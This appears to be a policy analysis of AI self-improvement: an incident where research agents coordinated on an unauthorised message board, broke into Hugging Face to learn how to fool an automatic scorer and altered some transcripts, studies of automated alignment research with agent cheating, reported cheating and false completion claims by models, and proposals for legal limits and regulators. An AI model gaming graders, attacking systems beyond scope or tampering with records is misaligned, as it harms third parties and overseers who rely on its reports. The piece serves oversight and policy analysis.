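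Staff also have to respond quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI planned to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolved the problem, CyberScoop reports. With 3,000 alerts a day, this would take about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, and false alarms that nobody reached in time would stop useful work. OpenAI intends the system for severe incidents, which should be much rarer, but OpenAI will be under constant pressure to limit the number of alerts by raising the threshold for them.

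### How OpenAI missed an attack by its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The main model was an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

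METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board on an internal service for software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were mostly trying to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

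OpenAI had several chances to notice. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued while agents could still use the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
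| 5 July | After an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and found evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

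The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. About a week later, an alert about separate activity against OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to the attack. Staff had first seen agents using a message board nearly eight weeks before that alert.

The security tools did raise alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and did not act on others. The people who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance even in early July, a problem that a more sensitive monitor would not have fixed.

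A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have helped more. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran one of those safeguards, an AI that reviews risky actions, on records of the incident and found that the safeguard would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

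This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and when they discussed deception, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But OpenAI made these estimates after it knew what to look for. In June, people had also seen an alert and let the test run. The next model may write less openly, as Astra's results suggest.

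The records of the agents' actions were less reliable. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different sets of records, and neither organisation explains the difference.

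Even after the incident, investigators could not read everything themselves. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. It used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and Fortune (2026) cited this as a reason to doubt AI monitoring as a main defence. But reconstructing a plot among hundreds of agents is harder than noticing that one agent is attacking a server, so a monitor could correctly raise the alarm even if people could not then work out what had happened.

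OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. By then, the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed past chains of thought, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of computer systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

### Can AI do the safety research?

If people can't keep up with the checking, AI might at least reduce the number of problems they need to catch by finding better ways to train safe models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

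For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and an AI reviewer checked their code before each run. The researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

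For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, to longer simulated conversations.

The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers were paid to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents found better methods for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. When scores are noisy, picking the highest of many exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was.

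In the trial most relevant to self-improvement, a model trained a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose only about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the Opus model's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. The result is impressive, but the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly two months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace.

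The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating. If it misses some kinds of cheating in its own behaviour, the true rate is higher.

#### The errors that nobody can check

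Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that success on such problems does not show that AI can take over safety research as a whole. They worry that AI researchers could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

Some tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have a clear standard of success, but safety research depends heavily on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers cannot safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal about the real danger.

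They must also combine the evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three clear it is 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all three clear it, the risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Each study could be sound given its assumptions, and the overall conclusion could still be badly overconfident. Shared false assumptions are more likely when AIs do the research, since copies of one model have the same weights and training.

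Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI's errors to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model under test. Future AI may also offer arguments that people cannot follow.

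Scientists usually correct their errors through further experiments. Physicists once widely believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. In safety research, the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how often such errors occur. Human safety researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence, and nobody has shown how much worse AI would be. But warning signs have already appeared where checking is easy. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

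The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that already had benchmarks, partly because of the dangers Bowkis and colleagues describe, and they don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research. People picked the ten problems, set the rules and decided what would count as success.

There is therefore a good case for using AI to search for fixes to problems that people can already measure, but a much weaker one for letting it decide what to measure or whether a model is safe enough. Conitzer likewise welcomes some help from AI but calls relying on fully automated safety research a "Hail Mary" that would still be better than nothing if companies go ahead with RSI anyway.

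Even the measurable part of safety research may not keep up with the rest of AI research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. An agent with 48 hours has time for at most 96 such runs, but only one test of a failure that takes two days to appear. The more serious failures may be slow to appear, while progress in capability is often quicker to measure. Automation could then speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

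## Where should a legal limit on self-improvement begin?

Each developer now decides for itself when AI is playing too large a part in building the next model. To set a legal limit, a government needs a trigger, meaning a fact that brings a legal duty into force. Speed limits have a good trigger because a radar gun can measure a car's speed, the driver can't easily fake the reading, and the limit applies before there is a crash. A limit on self-improvement likewise needs a trigger that regulators can observe, that companies can't easily game, and that takes effect while there is still time to act.

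A vague trigger can weaken a law for years. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cited a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, nobody had settled which incidents were critical enough to report.

### Measuring the model

The easiest trigger to observe is the amount of computation used in training, which a company can calculate before it starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Clusters of that size are hard to hide, and few companies make the chips.

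In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law for models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. But today's frontier models all exceed the compute threshold, and a company needs no extra training compute to start using a finished model to develop the next one. A compute threshold can therefore determine which companies a law covers, but not when their self-improvement has gone too far. Training compute also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as algorithms improve.

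On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on what training achieves. His measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a line that nobody crosses until they reach a safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought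 monitoring.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ is 1,190 for both. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their scores per token are 0.92 and 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies also train and test on different data.

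Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

Capability tests can cover those later gains, and evaluators can run them before a company starts using a model. A law might apply, for instance, once a model can complete a month-long research project without help. But good models eventually score near the maximum on a test, and some recognise when they are being tested. A company that faces a legal limit also has less reason to show its model's full abilities. Regulators would have to replace the tests regularly and have independent evaluators run them.

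### Measuring the research

The share of research that AI does is closer to what the law is meant to limit, but companies could easily manipulate it. Suppose the limit is 30%, and AI leads 30 of the 100 tasks on a company's list. The company could split one of the human-led tasks into ten smaller ones and report 28%. The share can also rise when AI takes over a lot of unimportant work, because it measures how work is divided between people and AI.

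An acceleration factor measures the result of automation more directly, but estimates of it are available late and have wide margins of error. Suppose a law applied at a factor of 2. Anthropic's benchmark data give a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so they would not be enough if the regulator had to prove that the company had exceeded the limit. If the company had to prove that it was below 2, the law would apply at once. Legislators would therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof as well as where to set the limit.

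A law could instead ban the dangerous activity itself, by forbidding companies from letting AI build a successor without meaningful human involvement. This avoids relying on a proxy, but the law would have to define "meaningful", because otherwise a company could employ someone to approve every proposal without reading it. A breach would also happen entirely inside the company, so the successor might already exist by the time a regulator learned of it.

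None of these triggers passes all three tests. A workable law would probably use compute and spending to decide which companies it covers. It would then use capability tests, checked against internal research records, to decide when stricter duties begin. A ban on AI systems building their successors without human supervision could serve as a backstop.

### What existing laws cover inside the company

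A legal limit triggered by public release would miss much of the self-improvement loop. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on three models that the public had never used. Sarma and colleagues write that research agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future models before they reached customers.

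| Law | Main trigger | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ training operations | Largely outside the Act if the company never puts the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with further duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state a summary |
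| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A similar compute line, aimed at large developers | Developers' safety plans must address catastrophic risks from internal use |

The EU law has the widest powers but exempts much of the research and development done before a model reaches the market. The two state laws address the self-improvement loop more directly. Policy analyst Dean Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, that both refer to risks from internal use and to loss of control.

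Neither state law limits how much research AI may do or requires a company to stop at any point. Developers write their own safety plans and must follow them. Ball thinks this flexibility may be a strength, because nobody yet knows the best safeguards, but he criticises both laws for providing no way to check that companies comply. Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball took no position on the accusation, but he saw the dispute as evidence that a law enforcing a company's own ambiguous wording needs a trusted body to interpret that wording.

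Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their real policy, and a law that enforces those commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its own thresholds.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to reach its threshold for automated research, as Zinner explains. One is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

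The second route depends on the pace of progress across models. Anthropic defines doubled progress as making two years' progress at the baseline pace in one year, which it distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. It compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison makes it harder to cross the threshold just by choosing an unusually slow period as the baseline. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. It is enough for the company to "observe or expect" the doubling, and its November announcement relied on expectation.

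OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 combined the same two ideas in different ways:

| Developer | Threshold for what AI can do | Threshold for the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of baseline progress in one, with AI a substantial cause |
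| OpenAI, "High" level | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Act as a superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost | AI use makes progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 |

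If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company could meet Anthropic's test and probably Google DeepMind's, depending on the baseline, but would still be far from OpenAI's "Critical" level. To reach that level, it would have to produce in one month a generation of models that would have taken five months in 2024. A regulator that enforced each company's own policy would therefore apply very different limits to similar research.

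The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier but does not require a halt. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, including its own models. It also plans more security research and systematic alignment assessments. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

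### Routine development or self-improvement?

A law limiting AI self-improvement also has to distinguish it from ordinary use of AI. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI) and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Her emphasis on configurations is useful because the same model can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. Sarma and colleagues similarly propose a taxonomy of activities relevant to RSI and look for policies that would work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow.

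A practical test along these lines would be whether an AI's work affects the next model, and whether a person understands and approves that work first. A model that repairs a customer's website does not affect its successor. When Claude found the faulty debugging flag in Anthropic's training systems, its work did affect the next model, but this was routine development with AI help because an engineer had chosen the task and could check the answer. If the company in the earlier example adopted the faulty grader after only another AI had reviewed it, this would be a small case of self-improvement without effective oversight, even if people still chose the company's overall research goals.

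Such a test would put a few changes to training code, data and graders under close control and leave most coding alone. But it would miss harmful changes that seem unrelated to training, and a regulator would need internal records to apply it.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed proposal so far from the head of a frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in some detail:

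1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before its general release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed third party would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
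3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would have access close to an employee's, so that they could check whether safeguards were adequate and worked as the company claimed.
4. **A speed limit on RSI.** A much more capable frontier model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait.
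5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reached a specified level of capability, the authorities could stop its training or deployment unless its safety and security met the standard for that level.

The proposal would close the main gap in existing law, because three of its principles expressly cover training or internal use and the waiting period applies only to those activities. Amodei does not specify the most important numbers, including how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies. He wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so that states could go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the law.

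Some critics think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. A permanent ban would also require finding a trigger, since regulators would need to recognise a forbidden system before a company finishes building it.

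### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also argues the wait would keep people active in AI development and give them more time for safety tests.

How much a mandatory wait slows a company depends on what the company does during it. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to create each new generation with the help of its latest model, and the law makes it wait 60 days before using that model. If all work on capabilities stops during the wait, the next generation takes 150 days. But the developer can still use its previous model. If work with that model goes half as fast, the developer completes 30 days' worth of progress during the wait and needs another 60 days afterwards, for a total of 120 days.

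In general, if G is the normal length of a generation, W is the wait and v is the relative speed of work with the older model, a generation takes

T = G + W · (1 − v)

as long as the older model does not finish the job before the wait ends.

| Wait | Length of a 90-day generation if work stops | Length if the older model works at half speed | Most rounds of feedback in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 104 days | 97 days | 26 |
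| 60 days | 150 days | 120 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 135 days | 4 |

The wait matters most when the new model is a large improvement. If work with the older model is 90% as fast, a 60-day wait delays the work by only 6 days. If it is 20% as fast, the delay is 48 days. Regulators would therefore slow large jumps much more than small steps, without having to predict how large each improvement would be.

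The last column of the table matters most for an explosion. No covered model could help build a successor until its wait was over, so a 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds of feedback a year, however fast AI became. The wait would not limit how much a model improved in each round, so an agency might need the power to extend it.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During this time, the company can still use the model for safety and security work if it has found the model safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company may lengthen the period.

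Two weeks is enough time for many automated tests but not for a thorough outside review. Even a 90-day wait would have ended before METR published its review of Anthropic's July models. The trial may still help show whether a company can separate safety work from capability work in practice. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and can end the trial at any time.

### Longer lags and caps

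*How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, goes further. One option it presents is to cap the capability of the AI that companies may use to automate their research, with a limit the government could raise over time. Readers discussing the plan quote a simple default that would allow only AI that finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist AI research.

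A nine-month lag would be much more restrictive than a 60-to-90-day wait. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a model nine months behind the newest one could handle tasks about a fifth as long. A model 60 to 90 days behind could handle tasks 60 to 70% as long, and a model 14 days behind could handle tasks over 90% as long. The nine-month rule would also apply to all AI research assistance, whereas Amodei's wait applies only after a significant jump in capability.

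Under a fixed lag, an inspector needs to know only when training ended and how a company used the model. A capability cap targets the danger more precisely, because it would not hold back an old method or a harmless small model, but the regulator would have to measure capability reliably. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring it with a combined index such as Epoch's, including some private benchmarks that companies could not easily train for.

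It also proposes minimums for how companies divide their computing power, which the government could adjust as measured capability changed. A minimum share for safety work, for example, would leave less for experiments and training runs that make models more capable. This would slow progress even if people did all the research, whereas a wait or a lag affects only AI's contribution. Regulators could use records to check how chips were used, but they would still have to decide which experiments counted as safety work.

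Some AI Futures Project readers have objected that a long lag could let capabilities build up without enough real-world evidence about alignment. A company might train several stronger models while its researchers worked only with an old one, and discover late that the stronger models share a flaw. Letting the newest model do supervised safety research, as Anthropic's trial does, would reduce this problem but reopen the question of what counts as safety research.

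### The border between safety and capability work

Many kinds of research improve both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A new model repairing a monitor during the waiting period might also make the training code 3% faster. A company could describe the whole project as safety research, and that description would be largely accurate.

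One answer is to restrict where the model's work can be used, whatever its stated purpose. During the wait, the newest model could study any safety problem, but nothing it wrote could enter the next model's training code, data or graders. Auditors could check this from records of code changes and datasets. The rule would delay some safety improvements, and researchers who read the new model's analysis may still use its ideas elsewhere. But it would stop the model from directly producing large parts of its successor.

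It is also unclear when training ends, because developers often save intermediate versions of a model and keep adjusting it after the main run. If the waiting period started only when the company declared training complete, staff could use a nearly finished version for research before then. A law could treat these intermediate versions as the same model and restart the waiting period after a substantial change to the weights.

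Companies could also avoid a threshold by taking small steps. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best one in use. A company could introduce three versions, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that had served a full wait. The second version would then be 8 points ahead and have to wait.

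These repairs make a rule harder to evade but also longer and more intrusive. That is a reason to start with the clearest cases, such as new models that write training data or change the training code, and to leave general advice to researchers outside the limit at first.

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Large companies can more easily afford lawyers and evaluators and withstand delays. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who fears that leading developers will write the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say how to stop officials from abusing their power to block a model.

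A waiting period that applied only to models that advanced the frontier would slow the leading developers most, and a rival two months behind could use the time to catch up. Revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt most start-ups, such as a small company that adapts an existing model. The rules are more likely to hurt a rapidly growing challenger, which might have to meet all the requirements just as it became able to compete.

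Verification need not be very expensive. Ball estimates that financial audits cost US public companies less than 0.10% of their revenue on average. AI audits may cost more, especially at first, because AI has no equivalent of accounting standards. Ball also warns that auditors could become too close to the companies they check, or join them in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. Le Pogam's worry about officials is a reason to give companies a right of appeal and to require regulators to explain their decisions. Both measures are compatible with Amodei's "clear procedure".

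### Could officials write a good standard?

Ball mainly doubts whether policymakers know enough to make AI development safer. When he wrote his essay, he opposed mandatory safety standards because he thought officials would probably design them badly and might make companies' practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. A detailed rule written now could force companies to keep a safeguard after a better one appears.

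He prefers private, independent organisations, under federal oversight, that check whether developers do what they claim, so that governments don't simply have to trust the companies. These organisations could also help turn good practice into technical standards, and would probably need a lot of AI to keep up with the work.

His objection applies less to a waiting period than to a rule about how to train or monitor a model. Officials would not have to choose the right safeguards, and a mistaken delay would be easier to reverse than a technical requirement. The wait would slow development substantially, but by a predictable amount. If the older model works at half speed, a 60-day wait makes a 90-day generation a third longer.

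His doubt applies more strongly to the definitions. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a significantly more capable model, replace the tests once models score near the maximum, and settle disputes about research with mixed purposes. To reduce the risk of error, legislators could set the basic duty and a minimum wait in law and let an agency revise the tests after public consultation. The rule would then be easier to update, but it would depend heavily on the agency's expertise.

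## Do regulators have the people, access and powers to enforce a limit?

An agency that enforces a limit on self-improvement needs staff who understand how developers train frontier models. It also needs access to companies' internal records, and the legal power to compel that access and halt work. It must act before the next model makes its decision irrelevant, and be independent enough to act against a company it deals with every week. These capacities depend on one another. Without legal powers, even a skilled team can test only what companies choose to hand over, and an agency that can impose huge fines will rarely find violations if it cannot see inside a company.

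### What regulators can demand today

| Body | People and money | What it can make a developer show | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff for all its work (2025) | Documents, and access to a model for testing, including source code if necessary | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
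| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026 | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | No dedicated technical agency; the emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | It cannot halt a model; penalties reach $1 million per violation |
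| New York, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | A new office inside the state's financial regulator | Safety plans and incident reports | It cannot halt a model; penalties reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Expertise and legal power mostly belong to different institutions. The British institute has one of the strongest technical teams in any government but cannot compel a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office has real powers, but they barely cover internal deployment. Its staff also fund research and promote the use of AI, so only some of them work on the safety of frontier models.

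Fines also have to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million by ignoring a waiting period, and the regulator detects one breach in five. The fine has to exceed $500 million for breaking the rule to lose money on average. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, which is just enough. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum. If the regulator had good access and detected four breaches in five, the fine would only have to exceed $125 million. Better information can therefore substitute for harsher penalties, at least with companies that respond to money.

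The US federal government has so far relied on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The order set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats it as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. The order asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. A month may be enough to test whether a model can break into computers. But the access period is set relative to release, so officials could first see a model after it had spent months helping to build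 its successor.

### Five years to write a rule, six weeks between models

The EU AI Act is the clearest case of how long a comprehensive law takes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
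| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply |

The Commission could open its first enforcement case against a model developer only five years and three months after it proposed the Act. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and without them the Act would barely touch frontier developers. The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. If the length of task that a model can complete doubled every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it would have grown about eightfold in that year.

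Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. A law may take five years, but a legislature has to pass it only once. After that, what matters is how quickly the agency can apply it. A less detailed law can also take effect much sooner. California's SB 53 took effect a year after it was introduced in January 2025, partly because it left companies to write their own safety plans.

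Applying a rule can still take longer than the gap between models. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If a regulator began a review of that length when a model finished training on 1 July, it would finish in mid-September. By then the company would have a newer model and be close to completing another, and its staff would have stopped using the one under review.

Without a waiting period, the company carries on while the regulator works, so delay favours the company. If a waiting period keeps a new model from contributing to capabilities research until the regulator has finished, delay costs the company money, which gives it a reason to hand over its records promptly. However, an agency with too few staff could then hold up harmless work.

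### How many inspectors would it take?

METR's review took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If five developers each produced nine new models a year and every model needed a review of that size, the 45 reviews would take about 1,240 person-weeks, the annual work of 27 people. Finishing each review in five weeks instead of eleven would require five or six people per review, if the work divides well.

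An agency of that size would be small for a government agency, and the British institute already employs several times as many technical staff. But METR studied only the pace of research, and an agency would also have to test each model, inspect security, investigate incidents and defend its decisions in court. Even if these tasks multiplied the work by five, the agency would need about 135 people, which a rich country can afford.

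Finding the right 135 people is harder. They would need to know how frontier training works now, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies. METR had help from two Anthropic employees whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. Both met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Even so, METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. An inspector without such help could easily misread even a complete set of records.

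Governments and AI companies draw on the same small pool of specialists. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. This spreads scarce knowledge, but company, UK and EU checks that appear separate might all rely on METR's methods and share its mistakes.

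### What METR saw and what everyone else saw

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of what deep access can achieve. METR got most of what it asked for, although in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose how much access it had, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

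Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because if METR is right that AI-driven research is dangerous, an exact account of which methods work best could spread the danger to companies with weaker safeguards.

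That argument against publishing the evidence has much less force against showing it to a regulator. Tax inspectors and drug regulators routinely read trade secrets that they may not publish. An agency could receive all 100 pages, ask METR and Anthropic its own questions, and publish only its decision. thezvi, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Sharing secrets with officials carries risks, since each additional copy can leak and a government might want the methods for its own AI projects. Inspectors could reduce the risk of leaks by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

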